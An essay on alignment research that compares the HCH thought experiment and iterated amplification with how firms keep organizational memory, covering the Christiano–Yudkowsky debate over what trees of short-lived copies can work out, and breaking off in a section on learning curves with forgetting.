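# Firms That Remember and HCH Trees That Forget

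## HCH, its short-lived workers, and what firms remember

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. A person answers a question with the help of copies of himself, each copy has the same help, and so on. The copies form a tree of workers, possibly an enormous one. Each copy works briefly, returns an answer and disappears, so none stays long enough to learn the job.

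Like HCH, firms divide work among people with limited time to get more thinking done than one person could. But a firm's employees stay for years, and its procedures, files and habits outlast them. Alignment researchers have taken encouragement from firms. Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarizes the training scheme behind HCH, gives the example of chief executives, who get orders of magnitude more done in a day through a large team than they could alone. But an executive's team keeps what it learned from earlier work, including knowledge of the clients, the product and which of last year's plans failed. An HCH tree has nothing like that to draw on, and it is an open question whether this limits what the tree can work out, changes how safe it is, or both.

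### One question, down the tree and back up

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer any question if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano first posted the idea in 2016 and offered it as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what a person would conclude given far more thinking than one life allows. A node is one run of the copied person, from receiving a question to returning an answer.

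Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can split up thinking, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose the root, or top node, of an HCH tree asks one node for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. The first can do the sum and returns 1,505,700. The second asks two more nodes for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, receives 250,950 and 5,019, and returns their total, 255,969. The root adds the two answers and replies 1,761,669. By then all four nodes below the root are gone. The root never learned how its second question was split up, and the node that computed 50 × 5019 didn't know its answer would be used to find 351 × 5019.

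In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver gives an example where forgetting wastes work, unlike in the previous one. Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture, but he sees that he could with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy of Hugh working on lemma A finds that he needs Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks for those. The copy working on Aa sees a proof and returns it. Proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure are passed back up the tree until Hugh at the root can say something about the conjecture. Vaniver adds that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because many branches need it and none can see the others' work. A mathematics department would prove it once and keep the proof in the library for others to use.

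The tree has to stop somewhere. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody works on the question. Christiano also concedes, in reply to the commenter cousin_it, that the definition fails to pick out a single HCH when the chain of questions never ends. Several sets of answers would then satisfy it, and some could be bad. Practical versions therefore limit the tree. In Ought's version, each node has a budget and decides how much of it to give a sub-question.

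Two parameters define the ideal case. Rafael Harth, another commenter under Christiano's post, writes them as subscripts on HCH, where *h* is the person and *t* is the time each copy has to think. Time a node spends waiting for an answer doesn't count towards *t*. People have used quite different values of *t*. Ought's programmers had ten minutes each in a 2018 relay experiment, the taxonomy assumes fifteen, and Harth considers an hour. In the case cousin_it put to Christiano, each copy has one day and ten queries, and the tree has ten levels.

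That last tree has about 1.1 billion nodes. At a day of work per node, it contains about three million years of labour, but no worker in it has more than a day's experience of the problem. Christiano's guess that such a tree could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity is contested. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any consistent setting of the variables makes the whole scheme work.

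### Weak and strong HCH

Christiano's original definition is now called weak HCH. In it, a node receives a question in plain text, may send plain-text questions to fresh copies, and returns a plain-text answer. His later version, strong HCH, adds pointers and repeated exchanges with the same node.

A pointer is a short reference that a node can pass on without reading what it refers to. Ought gives the example of sorting a list with a million entries. No one could read the list in fifteen minutes, let alone copy it into a question, so weak HCH can't even begin. With pointers, a node can receive "the list at #1", open it far enough to see the first entry and a pointer to the rest, and hand that second pointer to someone else. Nodes can read a book the same way, a few sentences at a time. With pointers and sub-questions, HCH can run any computer program, since each node could carry out one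 step of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) by looking at one square of its tape. This doesn't show whether short-lived people could think up the right program.

Repeated exchanges also use pointers, in this case to nodes. When a parent asks a new node a question, it gets back an answer and a pointer to the node's state after answering, in which the node remembers the question and its reply. The parent can send a follow-up to that node and get another answer, with a pointer to the newer state. Earlier states stay unchanged, like saved positions in a game, so the parent can return to the first one and ask something different, and that copy won't know about the follow-up.

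What survives in each version is therefore fairly exact:

- In weak HCH, a node's answer survives in the mind of its parent until the parent replies. The node's dead ends, rough work and sense of which approach looked promising all go. Once the root has replied, only the root's answer remains.
- In strong HCH, the material behind pointers survives as well, and so does every saved state of every node, for as long as some node holds a pointer to it. After the root replies, these too are out of reach unless the person who asked carries pointers over into the next question.

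Even weak HCH can accumulate results within one question. A parent can include the first answer in its second question, and the second answer in its third question, so much of those three million years could run in sequence. But everything passed along has to fit into text that the next person can read in time.

Strong HCH has storage, but stored material never changes. Consulting a saved node creates a new state beside the old one, which stays as it was. Ought defends this restriction by saying that it keeps the worker's instructions simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If one node could alter material that a distant node relied on, it would be harder to say what counts as helping.

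People use "HCH" to mean different things, which weakens arguments about it. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a reader's guide with which Christiano had no major disagreement, warns that most people mean the weak version, whereas Christiano came to mean the strong one. In strong HCH, as the FAQ describes it, nodes can read and write a shared external memory and talk to one another directly. This allows more sharing than saved states do, since a note left by one node can reach another that never asked for it. Ought lists another design, which gives the tree something close to a firm's working files. Every workspace stays open after its answer has been returned. Later workers come back to improve it, and each change marks the parent's workspace as stale, so that someone must revise that too.

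The definition of strong HCH also leaves open how often a parent may return to the same node, and how forgetful strong HCH is depends on this. Asking a child a single follow-up question barely departs from the weak version, but if a parent returns ten thousand times, the child is in effect an employee and the limit *t* no longer means much.

### Why the workers are so short-lived

Nobody can build HCH, which calls for limitless perfect copies of a person. Iterated amplification is a training scheme meant to approximate it, and the short episodes come from there. Cotra's post illustrates the scheme with a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do an assistant's work as H would do it. H then works with many copies of A[0]: one schedules the client's meetings, another orders lunch, a third balances the budget. This group is slower and more expensive than A[0] alone but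 makes better decisions. Forming the group is amplification. Distillation then trains a single fast model, A[1], to reproduce the group's answers, after which H works with copies of A[1], and the cycle repeats:

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by a similar loop. Its network suggested moves, a slow search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network then trained to predict what the search would choose. A commenter under Cotra's post calculates that if A[0] is useless and H consults two copies of the current model in each round, A[n] imitates an imagined group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

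HCH is the idealised limit of this process. Christiano also defines a version that could be built with a real prediction algorithm P. This version, HCHᴾ, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. It can be no more capable than P, and Christiano did not expect it to be as capable.

The human appears in every round, and distillation needs examples of that human's group at work. Short examples are much faster to collect. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for ten years supplies one example of a ten-year career, or 120,000 examples of ten minutes. A learning algorithm can learn something from 120,000 examples but very little from one, which would also take a decade to collect. Short, isolated episodes also help the training data capture the worker's thinking, because someone who has a few minutes and sees only the text in front of him can build up little in his head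 that the data don't show.

The designers accepted short-lived workers to get data that a model could learn from, not because they thought forgetting was good for reasoning. Cotra's post even lets H use external memory, and one of its conditions for success is that some human experts could solve anything an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given assistants as intelligent as themselves and unlimited memory and time.

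Training carries something from one round to the next, since A[1] has learned to do what H and the copies of A[0] could do together. But if distillation works as intended, A[1] gives the same answers that group would have given, only faster. A group of people who had worked together through all those rounds might have started giving different answers.

### What a node knows

HCH does have memory, since a copy of a forty-year-old starts with forty years of it. Discussions of HCH often confuse three things: prior knowledge, working context, and learning carried forward. Suppose an accountant has to find out whether a company is hiding a loss. Her prior knowledge is the accountancy she knows when she arrives. Her working context is what she picks up over some hours with the books, such as which subsidiaries look odd and which explanations she has ruled out. Her learning carried forward leads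 her to check the leases first at her next audit, because the last company hid its loss there.

Each node in HCH has all of the person's prior knowledge. Its working context is limited to what it can build up in time *t* from its question and the answers it receives. It carries no learning forward, except for what strong HCH saves behind pointers. Because *h* can be a mathematician, the years of training that mathematics requires don't show that HCH must fail. The stronger worry is that a problem may require understanding that a person can gain only by working on it, and that gaining it may take longer than *t*. The objection by cousin_it that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus is of this second kind, because the people in Christiano's example start without calculus.

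The person could acquire more prior knowledge before he is copied. He could study a manual on how to divide questions, settle on abbreviations and practise for a year, and every node would then start with what he had learned. This is like a firm that trains its whole workforce once before it opens and never trains them again.

Real workers, unlike those in the ideal, can't be frozen while a sub-question is answered. Ought considered three substitutes. The organisers could stop the clock, but the worker would go on thinking. They could have the worker write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but then the worker couldn't judge the answers as they came in. Or they could hand the workspace to a new person whenever an answer arrived. Ought preferred the last option and accepted that it loses whatever the first worker had in mind, as long as workers can leave notes. Follow-up messages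 are handled the same way, with a different person reading the record and answering as if they had been there all along.

People working under that arrangement forget more than a node in HCH does. When an ideal node asks about lemma A, it still remembers why it asked when the answer arrives. A replacement worker has to work out the reason from notes. Poor results from such teams are therefore weaker evidence against HCH than they seem, and good results are somewhat stronger evidence for it.

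### What firms keep, and where

The tree lacks what management researchers call organizational memory. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson set out the idea in 1991, and Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, quote their definition of it as information from an organisation's history that its members can use in present decisions. A forgotten report in a locked cabinet doesn't qualify, because members can't use a report they don't remember.

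Walsh and Ungson divide a firm's memory among six stores, five inside the firm and one outside. Individuals remember what happened. Culture holds the ways members have learned to see problems and feel about them. Procedures, which Walsh and Ungson call transformations, hold the logic by which the firm turns inputs into outputs, such as an order into a delivery. The structure of roles stores a view of the firm's surroundings. For example, a firm with an export department has at some point learned that exports need one. The layout of the physical workplace reflects decisions about who needs to work near whom. The outside store consists of archives the firm does not control, such as former employees' recollections, regulators' files and press reports.

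Walsh and Ungson's influential paper classifies organizational memory but does not measure it. Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, counted more than 300 articles that cite the paper, but warned that the count does not show what those articles took from it. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study of organizational memory, and that the situation had hardly improved in the following fifteen years. Scholars even disagree about whether a firm can literally remember. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön thought organizational memory was only a metaphor. The comparison with HCH does not require settling that dispute, because information kept in a procedure has the same effect however one describes it.

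Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people in firms with several units in German-speaking Europe, mostly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Firms with more standardised procedures reported better organizational memory. Codification, which means writing knowledge down and storing it where others can find it, statistically accounted for the whole link. A survey of what employees report cannot establish cause, but the result is mildly encouraging for HCH because written text is the only channel a weak HCH tree has.

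Writing for strangers takes time. Fiedler and Welpe quote a user of the Notes software, interviewed by Wanda Orlikowski, who complained that a comment could take forever to write because strangers would read it and it had to be accurate and unambiguous. Before, he would have kept a rough note and explained the matter aloud. A node with ten minutes has to spend some of them writing this carefully for every question it asks and every answer it gives.

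Some knowledge can't be written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. A copy of a person keeps whatever tacit knowledge that person already had, so a copy of a skilled diagnostician has the same skill, even if no one can describe it. But when a node develops a feel for a problem during the work, its answer can include only the part it can describe. In strong HCH, the parent can at least ask that same node about a new case, and so use its feel for the problem without anyone having to put it into words.

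The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms keep much of their operating knowledge in routines, which they remember by carrying them out. A routine can involve a dozen people who each know their own part and respond to cues from the others, even though nobody could write out the whole. Fiedler and Welpe point to another part of the same work: a routine also reflects a settlement among members of the firm, who have stopped arguing about who does what. An HCH tree doesn't need such a settlement, because its members are all the same person. But it also can't develop a routine through practice. If two nodes find a good way to divide a calculation, the next pair will have to find it again.

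The social psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s, starting with couples. One partner remembers the birthdays and the other the insurance, and each knows when to ask the other. Transactive memory combines what each person knows with a shared directory of who knows what, and it lets a group use more knowledge than any member could hold. People build the directory by working together, so a newcomer starts with almost none of it.

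### What identical copies get free

The tree has an advantage here. A new employee spends months learning what colleagues mean by "urgent", who is reliable with figures and how much explanation the person in the next office needs. A node knows all this immediately. Its colleagues use words as it does and share its standards of proof. It knows exactly what they are good at, and it can predict how they will misread a question because it would misread it the same way. Much of a firm's memory helps different people understand one another, and HCH has much less need of that.

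Only true copies have this advantage. When an experiment puts a different stranger at each node, the strangers may lack a common vocabulary, and a question that is clear to its author may confuse the next person.

A directory is also of no value when every node knows the same things, because no node has expertise that the others lack. Fiedler and Welpe describe specialisation in firms as a trade-off, in which people gain deep knowledge of one component but somebody has to define and write down more interfaces between components. Weak HCH has the interfaces, but its nodes have only as much deep knowledge as they can pick up before their time runs out. Strong HCH can develop specialists that last for one tree by returning to the same saved nodes, but then some node has to keep a directory of which pointer leads to which specialist.

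Walsh and Ungson's six stores, together with Wegner's directory, have these counterparts in HCH:

| Store | In a firm | In weak HCH | In strong HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | An engineer recalls why the last design failed | The person's knowledge from before the copying; a node's own experience ends with its answer | The same, plus saved nodes that any holder of the pointer can question again |
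| Culture | Staff absorb the firm's way of seeing a problem | One person's outlook, the same in every node and unable to develop | The same outlook, which can shift within a saved node |
| Procedures and routines | Practised steps turn an order into a delivery | Methods the person knew beforehand, or that fit into a question | Also methods written down behind pointers; nodes still cannot practise them together |
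| Structure | Roles and reporting lines last for years | Parent and child, for one question | A saved node can keep a role until the root replies |
| Workplace | The layout puts people near those they need | None | None physically; a set of linked documents comes closest |
| Outside archives | Former staff, regulators and newspapers hold records | None, unless the person may look things up | The same, though one node can pass another a pointer to what it found |
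| Who knows what | Colleagues learn whom to ask | Free for abilities, which are identical; no lasting experience to keep track of | Free for abilities; for experience, a node must track which pointer leads where |

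## Arguments about what a tree of short-lived people can work out

Hard problems may not need the kinds of memory that HCH lacks, but Yudkowsky thinks some do. He describes one such problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

### People who have one day

Yudkowsky imagines a smart person who knows arithmetic but very little other mathematics, and who can understand algebra after a day of study. Any number of copies of him can exist and send one another messages, but each runs for at most one day in total. Yudkowsky asks how these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives of the network's error without writing out the full table of them, called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

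Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, which was already out of date, because he knew of no everyday picture that explains it. A second derivative on its own is easy to picture, since anyone who has been in a car has felt acceleration. He doubted that any picture of Hessian-free optimization would be good enough to design with, and he thought people without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with such a picture even if one existed.

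The first person spends his day reaching algebra and writes down what he learned. His reader is a fresh copy who knows only arithmetic and must learn algebra before he can use anything built on it. With excellent notes, he might do that by midday and start on calculus. But eventually someone must learn algebra, calculus and the theory of neural networks in a single day and still have time to think of something new. Yudkowsky could see only one way around this. The people could carry out, step by step, an AI program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He didn't accept this as an answer to his challenge.

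Yudkowsky had less objection to copying people who live longer. He believed a civilization of long-lived Christianos could "do nice things", though it might go wrong in other ways. But the training scheme needs short runs, so it can't use such people. He had also understood that a realistic version would start with agents less capable than an average human. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

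Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with Go programs. AlphaGo's training works because the rules of Go determine who won. Suppose instead that a network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. Someone trains a second network to play immediately as the first would after 100 steps, runs the second for 200 more, and repeats this. If the original network would have stopped improving, its successors will stop too, because nothing outside them shows which moves win. He concluded that amplification can get no further than the person could get in the limit.

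Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting the person think for as long as he likes. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers. But a person who thinks for years remembers those years, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a tree of his copies would get equally far.

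### Christiano's call for an experiment

Christiano's most direct reply was that somebody should run the experiment. He first wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail. He ruled out Hessian-free optimization as a test because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought they disagreed about how far people can decompose thinking, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

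In the comments, he said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, without becoming "human transistors" who follow rules blindly. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years, though only partial ones for hard tasks. In those, machine learning would do some of the work, or ordinary people would stand in for parts of the tree that a critic could then ask to see in full.

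Two years later a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano answered that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped, and that researchers were then studying problems easier than Hessian-free optimization. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. A project can run late for those reasons even if its central idea is sound, so the delay is stronger evidence against his forecast than against HCH. Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, had a weak intuition that many important tasks are hard to decompose, but he too expected experiments to settle the question.

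### Three million years of work, a day at a time

Christiano's guess that one-day people could get from no calculus to general relativity was bolder. It concerned the tree with ten levels and ten queries per person, in which the number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

or about 3 million person-years of work at a day each. Christiano offered the guess only as a ballpark, and on the assumption that the nodes could use pointers. He added that it depended on the person, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

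Such a tree has plenty of labour. Newton began working on calculus about 250 years before Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Three million person-years would keep 12,000 people at work for that whole period, and for most of that time probably far fewer people were working on the relevant mathematics and physics.

But the labour is awkwardly distributed. A billion of the nodes, or 90%, are at the bottom of the tree and can't ask anyone anything. Each of the root's ten questions sets off about 300,000 years of work, and the root has one day to take in all ten results. If he does nothing but read for eight hours, he has 48 minutes for each.

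cousin_it objected that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus, and he asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree. Nobody in the thread described them.

This objection is about the longest stretch of learning available to any one person, which is a different limit from total labour. Suppose a new node needs time *r* to learn what others have already worked out before it can add anything. If there are *N* nodes and each has time *t*, the useful work they can do is at most

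*N* × (*t* − *r*)

and it is zero if *r* is longer than *t*. If *r* is two days, then increasing the number of one-day nodes from a billion to a trillion achieves nothing, while giving each person three days would free one useful day from each. Firms have to pay *r* as well, but they pay it once per employee. Someone who takes three months to learn a job and stays for five years spends 5% of that time learning it.

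In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists, thinking one after another for a week each, could really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. The sceptic thought they would probably succeed, and found it plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could reproduce any intellectual progress humans have made. The sceptic was much less confident about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, although they would have about ten thousand times as much total time as the 100,000. The sceptic thought that ten million of these ten-minute scientists, with 190 years between them, would fall short of one scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors.

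The commenter's reason was a guess about *r*. A newcomer might need a day or two to absorb a good summary of the progress so far. That would leave most of a week for new work, but someone with only ten minutes could never catch up. Another participant could easily imagine even a week being too short, with a scientist spending all of it catching up before being replaced by another who does the same. Neither had measurements, and *r* surely differs from problem to problem.

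### Whether anyone has to hold the whole theory

Christiano replies that *r* can be small, because no single person has to learn the whole theory. Nodes could refer to a theory as whatever satisfies conditions A and B, with one person responsible for A and another for B.

Routine calculus shows how this might work. To differentiate x² sin x, a node needs only a sheet of rules. It applies the product rule by asking one copy for the derivative of x² and another for the derivative of sin x. They look up 2x and cos x, and the node combines their answers into 2x sin x + x² cos x. Nobody involved needs to be fluent in calculus or to have seen the sheet before that day. Christiano claimed that anything people can formalize can be divided among many workers in this way. On his view, people can use formal rules to reach the same conclusions they reach by intuition, only more slowly, and a very large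 tree can use the slower method.

But in this example somebody has already written the rule sheet. Yudkowsky's people would have to write it themselves, and first they would have to see that a rule for products was worth having. They would have little reason to look for one if they had no intuitive grasp of rates of change.

Research may also involve more information than workers can hand over. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, one table of numbers contains everything the next step requires, so a worker can pass the table to another and leave. A researcher deciding what to try next draws on much more, including which ideas failed and why, and how promising the neighbouring ideas looked at the time. A commenter called this "wide" state and suspected that important scientific problems are full of it. The commenter imagined a Go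 program that improves its intuition during a game, so that what it learns from one line of play changes how it judges another. Separate nodes, each following its own line, would miss what could be learned from the other lines.

Christiano replied that a node could rerun the other line of play as a sub-question. The repetition would be wasteful, but he never meant the imagined tree to be efficient, since training would replace most of it with a fast model. He also proposed spreading the wide state over many people, but conceded that nobody yet knew whether that would work. He asked for an example of scientific understanding that many short-lived people could not hold between them. No one in the thread offered one, so both sides were still relying on intuition.

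### Computing without understanding

A worker with no memory can take part in any computation, provided there is somewhere to write. Suppose the task is to add 1 to the binary number 1011, which is eleven. The first worker looks at the right-hand digit. A worker who sees a 1 changes it to 0 and passes the job to someone who looks at the next digit to the left. A worker who sees a 0 changes it to 1, and the job is over. Here the first two workers each change a 1 to a 0, and the third changes a 0 to a 1. The result is 1100, or twelve. Each worker sees only one digit and doesn't need to know that the digits form a number.

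A Turing machine works the same way with a longer list of instructions. Each worker sees the symbol in one square of the tape and a label passed on by the previous worker. The worker looks up that combination in the instructions to find what to write, which way to move and which label to pass on. All other information is stored on the tape. Strong HCH bans altering stored material, but a worker can instead write a new square and attach a pointer to the unchanged rest of the tape.

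That HCH can run any program says nothing about what its workers understand. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. When Christiano described people who live for a day and route messages to one another with no idea of the whole, Yudkowsky called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Such a bureaucracy could turn out a design for Hessian-free optimization although no one in it could say what the design was for. (Yudkowsky also denies that the good intentions of its members would pass to the whole, which is a separate dispute.)

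A correct program gives correct output whether or not the people running it understand it. For capability, the difficulty is finding the program, and the tree can't do that by testing every candidate. If each of the billion bottom nodes in Christiano's example tested 10,000 candidates, they could cover every string of nine letters but not every string of ten. Useful programs and proofs are much longer than that. Somebody has to guess well where to look, and people usually make good guesses about things they understand.

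Most of the work Christiano has in mind falls between changing digits and doing science. Someone at a node who takes a derivative using a sheet of calculus rules knows what kind of object they are handling and would notice an obvious mistake, but may not know why anyone wants the derivative. Christiano hoped for decompositions that look "fair", with nodes that use their judgement. It is still unclear how much a node must understand for its work to count as fair, and an experiment meant to settle the argument would need a more precise standard.

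### Ramanujan's eye for a problem

Discussions of HCH often turn to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan because he seemed to know things without being able to say how. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 upwards. The task was to find the house for which the numbers of the houses to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), which gave the solutions for streets of every length. He said that when he heard the problem, he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

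The explicit route is fairly short. If the house has number x and the street has n houses, the two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is Pell's equation, which mathematicians can solve with continued fractions. The first solutions are house 1 in a street of 1, house 6 in a street of 8, house 35 in a street of 49, and house 204 in a street of 288. Only the last street is the right length, so the house is number 204.

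Nodes that don't know Pell's equation could still solve the puzzle. There are 451 possible lengths from 50 to 500, so 451 nodes could each take one length n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The node with 288 would find that it is. The root would then have the right house, but no hint that a single continued fraction produces all the solutions.

Some of Ramanujan's flashes of insight are less mysterious than they look. An experienced number theorist could plausibly see the link to Pell's equation within a minute, and continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. In another story, the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who went through all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan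 kept before he came to Cambridge, says Ramanujan had already recorded this result in one of them. On Berndt's account, the reply owed more to years of accumulated work than to sudden insight. That doesn't help HCH much, since a node has only the accumulated work that its person brought to it.

If the copied person is Ramanujan, every node starts with his intuition for problems. The difficulty arises when a tree needs expertise that its person lacks. Christiano had explored the strong assumption that HCH with a budget of *kN*, where *k* is a small factor, would know everything known by any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of *N*. One such computation might be an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims with explicit arguments, but that doesn't show that explicit arguments could have produced them.

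Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's scheme, thought that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover before it could match it. This would mean untangling opaque algorithms and perhaps developing new theory to explain why they work. The work required could grow faster than *N*, and possibly faster than any fixed power of *N*. Suppose *N* is a million and *k* is 100. Christiano's assumption then allows 100 million units of work, but if understanding the prover takes *N*² units, HCH needs a trillion. Requirements this large threaten the scheme's purpose, which is to build AI assistants that can compete with unaligned alternatives, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*.

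Wei Dai made a tighter argument about skills that exist only in a trained brain. Someone may have learned a task in a way that stores the method in the connections between neurons, so that it can be used only by giving that brain the kind of input it trained on. A translator who has to read a whole sentence to understand it can't use that skill in a tree where each node sees only a word or two. Christiano accepted the argument in his comments under Yudkowsky's post. He said HCH would have to relearn the task from scratch, and would need access to any facts about the world that the skill depended on. For him the important question was whether enough copies of a person who had never trained at the task could eventually do it. He therefore conceded that HCH can lose expertise its person already had, and his case for HCH depends on its ability to relearn.

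Rafael Harth, who had described HCH in terms of the person *h* and the time *t*, doubts that much relearning can happen. He sees intuition as ordinary, because in all conscious thinking people are aware of the results but not of how their brain produces them. They catch a ball, or know that 8 × 5 is 40, without seeing how they do it, and they speak of intuition only if they can't explain the result afterwards. HCH can divide a question into smaller questions, but not what happens inside a person between reading a question and thinking of an answer.

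Harth calls these hidden steps "primitives". An expert has more powerful primitives than a beginner, and people usually acquire them through talent and long experience. A popular estimate for mastering a field is 10,000 hours. Harth doubts the figure is literally true, but it would amount to 1,250 eight-hour working days, and a node in Christiano's tree has one day. He allows that nodes can form some new primitives as they work, since all learning probably involves this. But a large class of primitives takes years to build, and nodes have only those of this kind that the person had before he was copied.

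Still, people can often do without a primitive. Someone who doesn't know 16 × 16 by heart can work out 16 × 10 and 16 × 6 and add the results. Harth's argument limits HCH only where no feasible chain of steps the person can already do gives the same result. The house puzzle has such a chain, and even a crude search succeeds. The harder cases are discoveries like the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks, where somebody had to guess what was worth proving before searching for a proof. Christiano suggests simulating such guesses by searching through many candidates supplied by the person's own hunches, but a novice's hunches would make that search very long.

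### Four ways to put memory back

Pointers let a node retrieve records, but being able to find a formula in a thousand-page treatise doesn't make the node fluent in the subject. Saved nodes also restore working context. Yudkowsky's challenge rules out bringing a saved agent back for a second day, because it limits each agent to one day in total. A tree with pointers is still strong HCH, as long as repeated visits don't extend a node's life far beyond *t*.

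**Caching answers** avoids repeated work. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. If a node that wants the 30th number asks one copy for the 29th and another for the 28th, and each copy does the same, the tree grows to 1,664,079 nodes but contains only 30 different questions. If the tree stores each answer and reuses it, 30 nodes are enough. Caching would also keep the mathematicians in Vaniver's example from proving the same lemma in thousands of branches.

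A cache of this kind leaves HCH's answers unchanged, provided the same question always gets the same answer. It doesn't make mistakes more dangerous either, because identical people given an identical question would all have made the same mistake. But it works only when two branches ask for the same thing in the same words. A mathematician in a library can also browse and find a theorem she would never have thought to ask about. If nodes can browse the cache, they learn things that no question or reply would have told them, and their answers may change. This moves the tree beyond weak HCH towards the shared memory that some people include in the strong version, though the cache still contains only what nodes wrote down.

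**Reference texts** reduce the time *r* that newcomers need. The root could ask one node to write an introduction to algebra that a fresh copy can master in an hour, then give that text to another node and ask for an introduction to calculus, and so on. Human science also relies on such texts. Students now learn in months what took the inventors of calculus years to work out. The author of a text for HCH would also know exactly what his readers find difficult.

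Texts can't reduce *r* to zero, however. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the sceptic about ten-minute scientists compared HCH to generations of alchemists, who could pass on their insights but were limited by what one person could absorb in a lifetime. If each layer of a subject takes two hours to learn even with the best possible texts, a node with an eight-hour day has two hours left for new work after learning three layers, and none after four. Progress past that point requires problems that people can work on without knowing every layer, which is again Christiano's claim about splitting a theory.

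Within a single question, texts like these are only material behind pointers, and the tree is still strong HCH. If the library is kept after the root replies, the answer to the next question also depends on earlier questions, whereas in the original definition it depends only on the person and the question. One could count the library as part of the next question, but then whoever asks is supplying the memory that a firm would have in its files.

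Distillation comes closest to restoring practice, because each round of training leaves something in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Repeated rounds might produce something like insight. The group solves small problems by searching, the model learns which guesses tend to succeed, and the group uses the model to search further in the next round.

One obstacle is that the human can't see what the model has learned. Suppose the task is to find a string of binary digits that passes some test, and training on short strings has taught the model to predict the first digit from the wording of the problem. To find a longer string, the human asks one copy of the model to search the strings that begin with 0 and another to search those that begin with 1. The shortcut helps neither copy, because he has already fixed the digit it predicts. He could ask the model which half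 is more likely to contain a solution and start there, which would recover this shortcut. But a shortcut that isn't a hint about where to look might remain unused in the model's weights.

Ideal distillation only produces HCH's answers faster, so if no tree of one-day people could invent Hessian-free optimization, a perfect imitation of the tree couldn't either. A real model might pick up skills in training that no node ever had, as employees do over years of practice. It could then outperform the tree, but its answers would no longer be HCH's, and trusting them would require a different argument.

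## Field studies of firms that lost people or stopped production

When a shipyard or an aircraft plant builds the same thing repeatedly, each unit usually takes fewer hours than the last. If production slows or experienced people leave, the hours may rise again. Economists have used that rise to estimate how much firms forget, a question Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about without such estimates.

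### A learning curve with forgetting

The standard model keeps a running total of a firm's experience:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that the firm retains from one month to the next. The cost of a unit, often measured in hours of labour, falls as K grows:

cost = A × K^(−b)

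Researchers estimate the constants A and b from the firm's records. If b is about 0.32, every doubling of K cuts the cost by 20%. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing, so K equals its total output to date and the model becomes the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose a yard builds ten ships a month and λ is 0.95. Its stock of knowledge levels off at 200, where the 5% it loses each month equals the ten it adds. Then the yard closes for a year. Since 0.95¹² is about 0.54, it reopens with 54% of its stock, or 108, and each ship takes about 22% more hours than before. After a year back at ten ships a month, the yard has regained a little less than half of what it lost.

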